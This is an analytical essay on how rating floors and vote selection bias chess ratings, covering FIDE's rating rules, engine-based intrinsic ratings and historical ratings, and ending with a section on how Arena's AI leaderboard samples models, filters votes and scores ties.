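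The bias is greater if the rating from each event has to reach the floor separately. According to Chess Daily News, the rules FIDE adopted in 2009 counted a newcomer's result in a Swiss tournament, the usual format for large open events, only if the rating calculated from those games was at least the floor. Suppose a player whose true strength is 100 points below the floor enters a series of events and meets three rated opponents in each. A rating based on three games has a standard error of about 173 points, so the player's rating will reach the floor in about 28% of the events. (The normal curve is only a rough approximation for so few games.) Ratings from those events will be about 207 points too high on average. After ten or eleven events, the player will typically have three that count, enough for a nine-game rating about 200 points above their true strength. Players of this strength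 can therefore get onto the list by entering enough events, whereas most of them never did under the pooled rule.

Overrated players also raise the first ratings of newcomers. FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating from their opponents' ratings, so if those are 20 points too high on average, the first rating will be about 20 points too high. In *Report about K factor*, a 2009 paper for FIDE, Sonas compares this to compound interest.

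### Why a high floor matters more than a low one

The surplus also depends on where the floor lies among the people trying to enter. Suppose newcomers come at random from the normal population described above, and their first ratings again have a standard error of 100. True strength then accounts for 300²/(300² + 100²), or 90%, of the variance in first ratings, and luck accounts for the rest. On average, a player's true strength is therefore 10% closer to 1500 than the first rating is. A newcomer first rated 2300 is overrated by 80 points on average, and one first rated 1100 is underrated by 40.

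With a floor of 2200, the listed newcomers' average first rating would be 2311, which is 81 points too high. The average excess would be 63 points with a floor of 2000 and 19 with a floor of 1400. With a floor of 1000 it would be only 4, because the list would also include nearly all the underrated newcomers.

In a report for FIDE, Sonas used the federation's tournament data from 1999 to 2008 to calculate the first ratings that more than 21,000 new players would have received under the July 2009 rules. He then compared each rating with the player's performance over the next 10 to 15 games. More than half of the players had first ratings of 2000 or above, and these ratings were about 60 points too high on average. That is very close to the 63 points in the example, but the agreement is partly luck, because newcomers to FIDE events were not a random sample of tournament players.

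New players with low first ratings did better than expected in actual games against established opponents. Those rated around 1600 should have scored 20% but scored 27%. First ratings were therefore too spread out in both directions, as the example predicts. These results confirm that luck distorts first ratings, but they don't isolate the effect of the floor, which was falling throughout the period.

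Stewart Reuben, who discussed the data with Sonas, suggested another explanation for the high first ratings. A game against an unrated opponent usually did not affect the established player's rating, so established players may not have tried as hard in these games. This would make first ratings too high even without a floor. Sonas's proposed correction allows for both causes. It adds an imaginary score of 4 points out of 10 to each newcomer's results, which pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, and it treats the opponents as 40 points weaker than their ratings.

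It is much less certain how far newcomers raised everyone else's ratings. In the same report, Sonas found that established players with K = 15 gained only about 2,000 points a year as a group from 2001 to 2008, a fraction of a point each. The effect could have been larger under the 2200 floor, but Sonas did not have good tournament data from before 1999. However, ratings at the top did not rise between 1975 and 1985, when the number of active players tripled and the floor stayed at 2200. Sonas acknowledged that he did not fully understand why the inflation rate had changed so much. Entry by threshold can cause inflation, but these figures do not show that it caused most of the inflation in chess.

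### Why FIDE raised the floor in 2024

By the late 2010s, newcomers had the opposite effect. Sonas's 2024 report compares first ratings in different periods. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of first ratings were between 1600 and 1899. Players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in their first 15 games as rated players, while those who started at 2000 or above lost points. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

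From 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and players who started in that range gained the most points afterwards. They took these points from established opponents, and Levanzov describes established players losing points in the same way since the pandemic. Sonas argues that the newcomers would have gained points even without improving, because their first ratings were too low.

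On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised the floor to 1400 and gave players rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time increase, as announced in FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024). According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*, a report on the website Chess.com, the increase was

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

The formula reduced every rating gap below 2000 to 60% of its former size, so a player rated 1000 moved to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700, and one rated 1950 to 1970. Sonas had found that the results of players rated between 1000 and 2000 differed only about 60% as much as their ratings implied. For example, players rated 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated 1400, rather than the 8% expected from their ratings.

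The change therefore moved the weakest players up to the new minimum, whereas a cut at 1400 on the old scale would have removed them from the list. Anyone comparing ratings from before and after the change has to convert them first, because a rating of 1600 in March 2024 corresponds to about 1333 in February.

Sonas tried minimums of 1000, 1200 and 1400 in simulations and found that deflation returned quickly if the lower ranges stayed open. The two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents also counter deflation by raising low first ratings. A newcomer who scores 1.5 points from five games against 1500-rated opponents has performed at about 1350, which is below the floor. With the two draws, the score is 2.5 out of 7 against an average of 1586, and the first rating is 1484. Sonas chose 1800 partly because a slightly high figure would help counteract deflation. FIDE also limited first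 ratings to 2200, so a newcomer can no longer enter at 2253 after a lucky tournament.

Newcomers near the floor are thus likely to start above their true strength, partly through luck and partly by design. Their extra points may offset those that improving juniors take from the pool, but they make individual ratings in this range less reliable. Otto Milvang, a member of FIDE's Technical Commission, objected to the change, writing that ratings between 1400 and 1600 were highly unreliable and that the new floor would not cure deflation. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, vladchess reports that deflation continued in data up to June 2025.

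### Missing masters in historical ratings

The record of early nineteenth-century chess is missing strong players as well as weak ones. Rod Edwards, a mathematician at the University of Victoria in Canada, calculates his Edo Historical Chess Ratings from surviving results between 1814 and 1947, according to his account in *Chess and other board games*.

*Rod Edwards historical chess ratings* (2016), an article on the chess news site ChessBase, describes Edwards's method. He fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each player counts as a different player every year. To keep ratings from changing too sharply, he adds an imaginary match between consecutive years. For example, the 1844 version of the English master Howard Staunton plays 30 games against the 1845 version, and the match ends 15–15. A rating difference estimated from 30 games between equals has a standard error of 347/√30, or about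 63 points, so the imaginary match allows yearly changes of about that size but makes much larger ones unlikely. Because very strong and very weak players are rare, Edwards then pulls extreme ratings towards the average, mostly for players with few recorded games.

Alexandre has the highest Edo rating for 1818, but Edwards does not believe he was the best player in the world that year. Edwards considers Deschapelles certainly stronger, and probably Petrov too, although Petrov is lower on the list. He raised the matter because a popular animated video had ranked the early players as if the record were complete. He has definite results for only a few players from before about 1840 or 1850, so many strong players are missing and the ratings of the others are very uncertain.

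Missing players distort ranks more than ratings. If the best player of a year left no results, everyone else moves up a place, but the estimated gaps between the others remain unbiased as long as whether a result survived did not depend on who won. It is hard to know whether that was true in 1818. Winners may have been keener than losers to see their games in print, which would bias the record in the same way as club players hiding some of their losses.

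The adjustment for rare strengths makes Edo ratings more accurate on average, but it pulls a strong player with few surviving results towards the average rating. This may be one reason why Petrov's rating is so low.

### Research based on the FIDE list

Psychologists use chess ratings to study how skill develops with practice and declines with age, and many have taken their data from the FIDE list. In *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014) warned that a list without weak players can give wrong answers. They compared the FIDE list with the German federation's database, which includes players of every level. Each had about 120,000 players in 2008.

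On the FIDE list, the average ten-year-old had a rating of about 1900, and ratings then rose slowly to a peak at age 39. The German players peaked at the same age but started much lower, improved faster and declined more slowly. The FIDE average for ten-year-olds was so high because most children of that age were too weak to be on the list.

A rating floor can also hide the causes of skill. Suppose that rating and hours of practice have a correlation of 0.5 in the normal population used above, so that players with an extra standard deviation of practice are rated 150 points higher on average. Among players above 2200, the correlation falls to 0.18 and the difference to 19 points. A researcher with data only on these players might conclude that practice hardly matters.

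Vaci and colleagues raise a similar concern about research on skill differences between men and women, which studies using the FIDE list have regularly found. Studies of the complete German and American databases also found differences in average and top ratings, but their data suggested that different rates of participation and dropping out could explain them. Researchers can't test this explanation on the FIDE list because it never included people who gave up chess before reaching the rating floor. The list also leaves out the games that players needed to reach the floor, which affects research on talent, because some studies have used the number of games a player needed to reach a certain level as a sign of natural ability.

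Vaci and Bilalić (2016), in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, add that the falling rating floor makes generations hard to compare. Older players had to be much stronger to receive a first FIDE rating, so plotting first ratings by year of birth would make newcomers appear to have become weaker. They also found that about 40% of the FIDE records lacked the number of games played in the year, compared with about 2% of the German records.

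In 2015 Vaci, Gula and Bilalić published a longer study of age and chess skill. *Researching age-related decline* (Wiesend, 2020) checked the study using the same data and found serious errors. The study defined experts as players who had reached a rating of 2000, but only 12,535 of the 40,617 Germans in its expert group had done so. Its graph of German ratings peaked at 2025, although the average was 1603, and Wiesend concluded that the curve was about 400 points too far to the right. The study also fitted a curve from age 10 to age 80 for every player, but none of the Germans in the data had been active for as long as 20 years, so most of each curve was extrapolation.

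Wiesend used a different model and found that FIDE players and above-average German players both lost about 160 points between their peak and age 75. If that is right, the two sources agree about ageing much more closely than Vaci and colleagues thought. Wiesend criticised the 2014 paper less. He thought its graph of the two rating distributions was closer to the truth, but rejected its claim that the distributions overlapped only at the top of the German range and the bottom of FIDE's.

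The rating floor is still a problem in his results. FIDE players who peaked between 2200 and 2399 lost about 100 points more with age than players who peaked higher. Wiesend thinks this is probably an artefact, because ratings near the floor are usually too high. Entry by threshold would produce this pattern, because these players would have been overrated when young and would have lost the excess over the following years, which looks like a steeper decline with age.

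One of Wiesend's own tests also leaves out weak players. To find out whether tournament practice slows decline, he compared FIDE players who were active at both 60 and 70, but included only those who were still rated at least 2200 at 70. The most active group lost 48 points over the decade and the least active group lost 31, a difference that was not statistically significant. The cutoff excluded anyone whose rating had fallen from, for example, 2300 to 2150, however much they had played. If practice does protect older players from large declines, this test would tend to miss the effect.

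## Testing a rating pool for inflation against outside evidence

Lucky players who just clear a rating floor should inflate ratings, while underrated newcomers should deflate them. To find out which effect has been larger, researchers need to know how well players with a given rating played at different times. Ratings alone don't show this, because if all players improve equally, their ratings stay the same.

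Statistics about the rating list have the same limitation. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that Anatoly Karpov led the list with 2695 as late as 1981, whereas 35 players were above 2700 in July 2026. Sonas found that the ratings at fixed world ranks rose by about 130 points between 1985 and 2009. At the time he doubted that better play or a larger pool explained the rise, partly because the gap between the 100th and 500th players had hardly changed, although a larger sample from the same population should have narrowed it. This is a good argument against pool growth as the only cause. But if strong players had all improved together, ratings at every rank would have risen by a similar amount, just as they would with inflation.

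Howard also reports that the average rating of players above 2205 has been roughly constant since the early 1980s. This is weak evidence that ratings are stable. In a normal population with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300, raising every rating by 100 points would raise the average of players above 2205 by only 10 points, because many weaker players would cross the cutoff and pull the average down.

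The moves of the games are evidence from outside the rating pool. In 1997 Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in the United States, reached second place on the national list with a rating of 2789. He had organised many events among a small group of low-rated prisoners and gained hundreds of points from them. Howard reports that a writer who looked at Bloodgood's games put his real strength at no more than 2300.

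### Measuring skill from moves

A chess engine is a program that searches ahead from a position and values the possible moves in hundredths of a pawn. The loss from a move is the value of the best move minus the value of the move played. Researchers can apply the same engine to games from any date, so their standard does not change as players enter and leave the rating pool.

Simple averages of these losses can mislead, because some positions are harder to play than others and because losses also depend on the score. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that the average loss was almost twice as large when a player was just over half a pawn ahead as when the position was level. Strong masters are unlikely to play half as well when slightly ahead, so the researchers concluded that people judge differences in proportion to the overall advantage.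 The researchers scaled the losses to allow for this.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, collected games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09 in which both players' ratings were within about 10 points of a round number such as 2400 or 2500. To avoid choosing games selectively, they took every suitable game from two large commercial collections. They used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 moves at each turn, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

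They used these values to model how players of each rating choose their moves. If p₀ is the probability of playing the best move and pᵢ is the probability of playing an alternative with a scaled loss of δᵢ, then

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

and the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. The parameters s and c describe the players. A smaller s means that they notice smaller differences between moves, and a larger c means that they make fewer serious mistakes.

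Suppose a position is level and has only two legal moves, one of them half a pawn worse than the other. The scaled loss is ln 1.5, or 0.405. With the values fitted to 2500-rated players (s = 0.093, c = 0.499), the model predicts that a player chooses the worse move 19% of the time. With the values for 1600-rated players (s = 0.168, c = 0.436), it predicts 26%.

Regan and colleagues converted the fitted values to the Elo scale. They calculated the average loss that each group would be expected to make on one common set of positions, so that no group's result depended on how difficult its own games had been. A straight line fitted to the 2006–09 data then gave

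intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15413 × expected loss

### Rating and move quality since the 1970s

The next table shows the intrinsic ratings that Regan and colleagues obtained for the groups rated 2200 and above.

| Official rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |
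| 2200 | – | 2173 | 2192 |

If ratings had inflated, the numbers in each row would fall from left to right. Between the first and last periods, they fell by about 20 points for players rated 2500 and 2600, and rose by 29 and 47 points for those rated 2400 and 2300. Regan and colleagues consider only the first three digits meaningful, so the table is too imprecise to show whether ratings shifted by 10 or 20 points. It does rule out inflation on the scale of the 130-point rise at fixed ranks, so most of that rise must have come from better play.

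Regan and Haworth had drawn the same conclusion from their fitted values, finding "little or no 'inflation'" and possibly some deflation. Regan and colleagues separately plotted the average loss in top tournaments against the players' average rating. For a given average rating, losses did not generally increase from the 1970s onwards, and they fell slightly after 1990 in tournaments averaging above 2650.

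Their argument from the number of masters is less convincing. They fitted a logistic growth curve to the number of players rated above 2200 and concluded that population growth could explain the increase without inflation. But the curve had three adjustable parameters, so it would probably have fitted a mixture of growth and inflation too. It correctly predicted that the number would hardly grow further. However, the fitted maximum was about 22,250, whereas Sonas's January counts stayed below 21,000 and began to fall after 2018. He interpreted the fall as a sign of deflation, because the rest of the pool kept growing.

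Intrinsic ratings are much less reliable for individuals than for large groups. Garry Kasparov's fell from 2813 at the Linares tournament in 1993 to 2481 there in 1994, while Karpov's rose from 2569 to 2917.

The choice of games can also bias intrinsic ratings. Regan and colleagues analysed 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open, including those of every player who had a FIDE rating of at least 2400 or scored at least six points out of nine. The 21 players with enough moves for a more detailed comparison had intrinsic ratings averaging 2557, 145 points above their FIDE ratings. When the researchers counted only games against opponents rated 2400 or higher, the difference fell to 47 points. They concluded that Canadian players' FIDE ratings were too low, but including some players because they had done well probably exaggerated the difference.

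A later study found clearer signs of deflation. *The Elo ratings* (Voigt, 2021) reports an analysis of more than 300,000 games that Voigt and Dirk Sebastian, both international masters, carried out with the engine Stockfish. The average loss at a given rating did not change significantly between 1993 and 2004, but then fell. Voigt concludes that by 2019 a given rating indicated stronger play than in 2000. Unlike Regan and Haworth, Voigt and Sebastian did not adjust for the difficulty of the positions, but this adjustment matters less in such large groups unless playing styles have changed.

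### Do better openings and engine training explain the result?

Players now memorise long sequences of opening moves that they have checked with engines. An engine will rate these moves highly even if the player could not have found them at the board. Regan and colleagues consider one version of this objection, which is that Karpov, in his best years, might have played 50 to 100 points better with a modern database. They reply that they measure the quality of the moves, wherever the moves come from. This is a reasonable definition of playing strength, but their results therefore cannot separate talent from preparation.

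Leaving out the first eight moves removes only part of the effect of opening preparation, which often goes much further. Voigt checked for the rest by dividing each game into blocks of five moves. Players rated around 2600 also made smaller errors later in the game, so opening knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

Training with engines might also lead players to match engines' choices more often without improving their results against people to the same degree. Sonas raised a related concern in 2009, that matching an engine's choices might show how "computer-like" a player was. This is unlikely to matter much for the years when the ratings at fixed ranks rose fastest, because engines in the early 1990s were still too weak to teach masters much. The intrinsic ratings for 1976–79 and 1991–94 are almost the same, although the rating of the 100th player rose from 2490 in January 1984 to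 2575 in January 1995. The evidence for deflation after 2004 is more open to this objection.

The engine's strength is another limitation. At the depth used, Rybka probably played at about 2650 to 2700, so it was no stronger than the best players whose games it analysed and may have missed their deepest ideas. Regan and colleagues also suspected that their model favoured positional players over tactical ones. Voigt and Sebastian used a different engine, and their results also show no inflation between 1993 and 2004.

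### Why rating pools tend to deflate

Elo expected rating pools to deflate, because most players leave stronger than they entered. If games only transfer points between players, someone who joins at 1400 and leaves at 1600 takes 200 points won from other players out of the pool. If 50 such players leave a pool of 1,000 every year and 50 new players join at 1400, the pool loses 10,000 points a year and its average rating falls by 10 points, even though the mix of strengths stays the same.

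Higher K-factors for juniors offset part of this loss. But when two juniors with K = 40 play each other, one still gains only what the other loses, even if both are improving. Sonas thinks this is probably the biggest weakness of the rules FIDE adopted in 2024.

The Scottish federation deals with it by adding points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score. If two juniors rated 1000 draw, each has done better than expected, so both gain points.

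Players can also improve for a time without their ratings rising, then take points from many opponents at once. During the pandemic, young players in some countries kept improving but played few rated games. Regan (2023), in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, gives the example of Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player officially rated 1845 whose strength he estimated at 2398. Whatever the result, each master who faced her ended up with about 5 fewer points than if her rating had reflected her strength.

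Regan's estimate came from a formula based on players' ratings in April 2020 and the time since then. At a tournament in Astana in July 2023, the formula raised the ratings of 63 of the 108 players. The adjusted ratings averaged 2341, and the players' moves indicated an average of 2347.

### Sonas's case for compressing low ratings

Sonas's evidence for deflation was that, over roughly five years, players with a 200-point advantage scored 68%, while the Elo formula predicted 76%. A score of 68% corresponds to a gap of 131 points. A favourite with K = 20 would lose about 16 rating points over ten such games.

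Bartlomiej Macieja, the grandmaster who had worked with Regan and Haworth, suggested that fast-improving juniors might have caused the difference. In a supplemental report for FIDE, Sonas tested this by analyzing only 2022–23 games between players aged 20 to 38. Between 2015 and 2021, players in this age range had scored 55.2% overall, exactly as their ratings predicted.

Among these players, he compared neighbouring 200-point rating groups below 2000. The lower-rated players were 188 to 196 points behind on average and should have scored 25% or 26%. They scored 34%, which corresponds to a gap of 117 points. That is about 60% of the rating gap, the same as in his wider analysis, even though this sample excluded juniors and older players. Random errors in the ratings probably explain some of the difference, because they leave favourites slightly overrated on average. Regan notes that this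 makes a small shortfall in favourites' scores unavoidable.

These results show that the ratings were too far apart, but they don't show whether the low ratings were too low or the high ratings too high. Sonas's calculation assumed that ratings above 2000 were correct, and Regan's engine analysis offers some independent support for that assumption. Between 2000 and 2800, the share of moves that match the engine's first choice rises with rating in a nearly straight line. Players below 2000 match the engine more often than that line predicts. If the same line holds below 2000, players officially rated 1000 play like players rated about 1400. A related measure, which also counts some of the engine's second and third choices, gives 1335.

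This argument assumes that the relationship is also linear at lower levels, which Regan treats as an open question. His own intrinsic ratings for players below 1500 were often only 100 to 200 points above their official ratings. The evidence therefore supported raising low ratings, but possibly by less than Sonas proposed.

Sonas's July 2023 proposal included a compression of ratings to a minimum of 1400, which FIDE later adopted. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, discussed a milder compression to 1200. Sonas estimated that deflation had removed about 110 million rating points from the system. The full proposal would restore about 70 million of them, and the milder version about 35 million.

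He also argued that deflation had reached the top players. The number of players rated 2600 or higher fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023. The grandmaster Michal Krasenkow opposed the compression because he feared it would lead to inflation.

### The lower floor as a natural experiment

FIDE gradually lowered its rating floor from 2200 to 1000 between 1993 and 2012, and so began to record much more low-level play. If the new players had been correctly rated and had stopped improving, this would not have changed what existing ratings meant. There were two reasons to expect downward pressure on ratings. A lower floor lets in fewer players whose first ratings are too high, and it brings players in earlier, when they have more room to improve.

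The changes were generally in the predicted direction. Ratings at fixed ranks rose by 7 or 8 points a year from about 1985, then by about 4 points a year after 1997, and Howard reports that the rise at the top later levelled off. Voigt found that players at a given rating began to make smaller errors after FIDE lowered the floor to 1600. Heavy favourites also became less successful. In games with rating gaps of at least 412 points and a favourite rated between 2400 and 2799, Sonas found that the favourites scored more than 95% in 2010–11, 94.2% in 2016–17 and 92.1% in 2022–23.

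The timing fits less well. Lowering the rating floor in 1993 and 2001 had no visible effect on average errors, even though the floor had been at 2200 for more than two decades before the first reduction. Deflation worsened after 2012, when the floor was no longer changing. The slower rise in ratings at fixed ranks may not indicate lower inflation, since the engine studies suggest that most of the earlier rise came from better play.

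Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the floor. In 2015 FIDE made it easier to get a first rating, and many juniors entered the pool. FIDE had also raised the K-factor for young players to 40, which should have reduced deflation. Better engines and databases helped players of all ages improve, and the pandemic then interrupted rated play.

The best available comparison is the period from 2010 to 2013, when the floor was already low but newcomers' gains and losses still roughly cancelled out. Strong deflation came only later, which suggests that the kind of players who joined mattered more than the floor itself. But the two are hard to separate, because the low floor let so many young beginners join. With a floor of 2200, they would have entered only after they had done most of their improving, or not at all.

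### What happened after March 2024

Before the reform, Sonas used real game results to simulate what would have happened if FIDE had compressed its ratings earlier. Compressing them in January 2022 would have reduced the shortfall in favourites' scores by about two-thirds. If FIDE had compressed them in January 2017, the number of players rated 2600 or higher would have grown by one by January 2023, instead of falling by 42. The simulations showed no sign of the inflation that Krasenkow feared, but Sonas assumed that players would have entered the same events and achieved the same results even with different ratings.

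In *FIDE rating changes*, Vlad Ghita, a chess coach who publishes as vladchess, examined the first seven months after the change. He found that players who joined between March and October 2024 had an average rating of 1571. Those who joined between March and December 2023 had averaged 1331, which the compression formula would convert to 1599. He had expected the new calculation to start newcomers further above the rating floor, but they were 28 points lower on the converted scale. However, new players in some countries are much stronger than in others, so a change in where the newcomers came from could have hidden an improvement from the new calculation.

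In his later analysis, vladchess found that the average rating fell by about 1 point a month up to June 2025, while some 3,500 new players joined each month. He took this as evidence of continuing deflation, but the newcomers alone could explain it. On a list of nearly half a million players, newcomers rated 140 points below the average would lower it by 1 point a month even if no established player lost points. Vladchess also found that the rating needed to be in the top 1% had fallen. Newcomers can cause this too, because the top 1% of a larger list includes more players and so reaches further down the ranking.

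Changes in players' own ratings are more informative. In *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, Ghita compares these changes by age, using data from 2021 to 2025. After the reform, players under 18 gained points more slowly, which he attributes partly to more accurate first ratings. Some of the slowdown comes from the compressed scale, on which the same improvement now adds fewer points. Players aged 35 to 49 continued to lose a few points, and those over 50 lost the most. Ageing alone could cause losses among older players, so these figures don't measure deflation directly either.

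Ghita also used nearly 200,000 international games from 2025 to compare federations. Players from Vietnam performed 101 points above their ratings and those from China 100 points above, while players from Austria and Switzerland performed 64 points below. More than 80% of FIDE-rated games that year were between players from the same federation, so these errors are slow to correct. Players from different federations meet too rarely for a single rate of inflation or deflation to describe FIDE's pool well.

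The most direct test of the reform would be to compare favourites' actual and expected scores since March 2024, as Sonas did for earlier years. A later rule change complicates this test for the highest ratings. Since October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap for players rated 2650 or higher, even when it exceeds 400 points. These players now gain less from beating much weaker opponents and lose more when they fail to win. *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, a report on Chess.com, says Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations of the change. Macieja objected that the Elo formula underestimates the weaker player's chances when the gap is very large. If he is right, the highest-rated players will lose points under the new rule even if deflation elsewhere in the pool has stopped.

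## Which arena votes count towards an AI leaderboard

FIDE can require organisers to register a tournament in advance and report its games, but Arena cannot require visitors to vote after reading two answers. Arena's ratings depend on which models it picks, whether the visitor votes, which votes it filters out, how it scores ties and when it stops picking a model.

One of Arena's rules resembles advance registration. Under its current policy, Arena cannot pause or end the test of a publicly available model once it has begun, and it publishes the score when the rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes. A developer therefore cannot withdraw a public model that starts badly, though it can withdraw a model it has not yet released.

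### How Arena draws the two models

At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and in at least 20% of battles both must be. Arena usually gives public models an equal chance of being sampled, but adjusts the chances for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of sampling new and leading models more often. The current version omits this example.

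Uneven sampling selects games by player and pairing, so if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, it affects the ratings' precision but does not bias them.

Singh and colleagues measured how unevenly Arena sampled models. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and calculated the share of each day's battles in which each model appeared. The highest daily share for any one model was 34% at Google and OpenAI, 22% at xAI, 18% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka, a smaller startup. Each battle has two models, so if 60 models were sampled equally, each would appear in 3.3% of battles.

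These figures overstate the usual rates because each is the highest of several noisy daily values. But on a day with 143 collected battles, the standard error for a true share of 10% is only 2.5 percentage points, so noise cannot explain a tenfold difference.

A model that appears ten times as often as another collects votes ten times as fast. When it has 3,000 decisive votes and a standard error of about 6 points, the other has 300 and a standard error of about 20. Reweighting the battles does not supply the missing information. When Arena improved its reweighting in July 2025, the confidence intervals became wider and more models tied in the ranking.

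In its reply to the audit, Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. It added that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule that Arena's organisers proposed in 2024, which favours pairs of models whose results are most uncertain. The two policies partly overlap, since leading models are often so close that it takes many votes to separate them.

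Frequent sampling also gives developers more data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to the model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only 20% of that model's data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a model from Meta. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve.

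Arena objected that an AI judge had decided these comparisons on a fixed set of prompts, so they did not show how people would vote. If the advantage carries over to human votes, reweighting cannot remove it, because the frequently sampled models would have become better at answering Arena's prompts.

### Visitors who do not vote

Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*. It excludes votes from its side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the models by name. The rule applies whatever the result and keeps out votes that a brand name might have influenced.

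A visitor who leaves an anonymous battle without voting has usually been able to read both answers, so the decision not to vote can depend on how the models did. There are no published data on how many battles end without a vote, or on whether abstention differs between models. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a piece of investment research, gives totals of 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June 2026, or about 12 votes per 100 conversations. But the conversations may include chats with a single model, which offer nothing to vote on, so the other 88% cannot be treated as abstentions.

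Turnout biases a rating when it depends on which answer visitors prefer, but low turnout alone does not. If visitors vote in 12% of the battles in which they prefer A's answer and in 10% of those in which they prefer B's, the recorded gap between A and B is too large by 400 × log10(0.12/0.10), or 32 points. This could happen without any intention to mislead. For example, visitors might leave once B's short answer has settled their question, but stay to vote after working through a long answer from A.

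Deliberate withholding is harder than in chess, because the visitor does not know which model has lost, but it is still possible. Singh and colleagues cite research in which attackers identified anonymous models from their answers and targeted their votes accordingly.

Visitors may also leave because they see no difference between the answers. Suppose they prefer A in 50% of battles, B in 20% and neither in 30%, and that a draw counts as half a win for each model.

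| Battles without a preference | A's recorded score | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded as draws | 65% | 108 |
| Half recorded as draws | 68% | 128 |
| None recorded | 71% | 159 |

Arena now counts some votes of the last kind. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its direct chats, which normally involve one model, into battles, and since May it has included these votes in its leaderboards. Visitors can pick an answer or skip, and Arena does not count skips. If people skip more often when the answers seem equally good, the votes are selected by result, and the same two models will appear further apart in these battles than in ordinary ones.

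Arena does correct for two other biases it found in these votes. One favours the model shown on the left, and the other favours models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

### Votes that Arena filters out

Arena removes some votes after visitors have cast them. The shares below come from its changelog.

| What Arena removes | Share of votes | What the decision depends on |
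|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of very common prompts | about 10% | The prompt |
| Conversations in which the user tries to identify the model | under 4% | The prompt |
| Votes from users with anomalous voting patterns | not published | The user's votes |

The first two filters do not depend on who won, but they can still change ratings by changing the mix of prompts. Arena treats the most frequent 0.5% of prompts as common and keeps a limited number of battles for each, so a model that is unusually good at these prompts loses points. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates from about 197,000 conversations sent to Cohere's models would have eliminated 20% of the prompts.

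The filter for anomalous users, which Arena added in September 2025, is more delicate because it examines the votes themselves. It is meant to remove arbitrary votes, which make models look more alike than they are. If one vote in ten is random, a model that would win 64% of sincere votes against another wins only 62.6% overall, and the rating gap shrinks from 100 points to about 90. Removing only the random votes restores the correct gap, but also removing sincere users with unusual tastes would make it too wide. Arena did not explain in its announcement how the filter works.

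Huang and colleagues used stricter checks in their smaller arena and accepted 1,291 of 1,685 votes in the first round. One check was whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. This removes careless votes, but it may also remove some of the clearest wins, where people voted quickly because one answer was obviously wrong.

Arena sometimes restricts votes by date as well. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Selecting votes by model and date causes no bias if the model and the voters stayed the same.

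Outsiders can check how Arena calculates its ratings more easily than they can check which votes it counts. Arena, then called LMArena, released the code for the calculation. But it publishes only part of its data, and Singh and colleagues found that the public datasets leave out battles with unreleased models.

### Ties and "both are bad"

Draws made up more than a third of the votes in a public log of 1.8 million Arena battles from April 2023 to August 2024, which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Ties accounted for 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" for 17.0%. Huang and colleagues, who fitted their ratings in the same way as Arena, counted either kind as half a win for each model.

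This scoring treats a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws depend more on the prompt than on the models' relative strength. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely than average for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings made little difference. Draws were only 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

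They also went through three sets of Arena battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. When they skipped the updates for draws, the predictions became slightly more accurate, even though they still had to predict the draws. The average relative improvement was 1.1% for the Bradley–Terry version and ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not improve accuracy.

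These results are good evidence that draws reveal little about relative strength, but they do not show that Arena should ignore draws. The researchers updated ratings after every battle, whereas Arena fits the whole record at once, so the improvement might not carry over. Ignoring draws would also change what the score means. In the earlier example, the gap would widen from 108 points to 159, although visitors would still see no difference between the models in 30% of battles.

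### Rising standards

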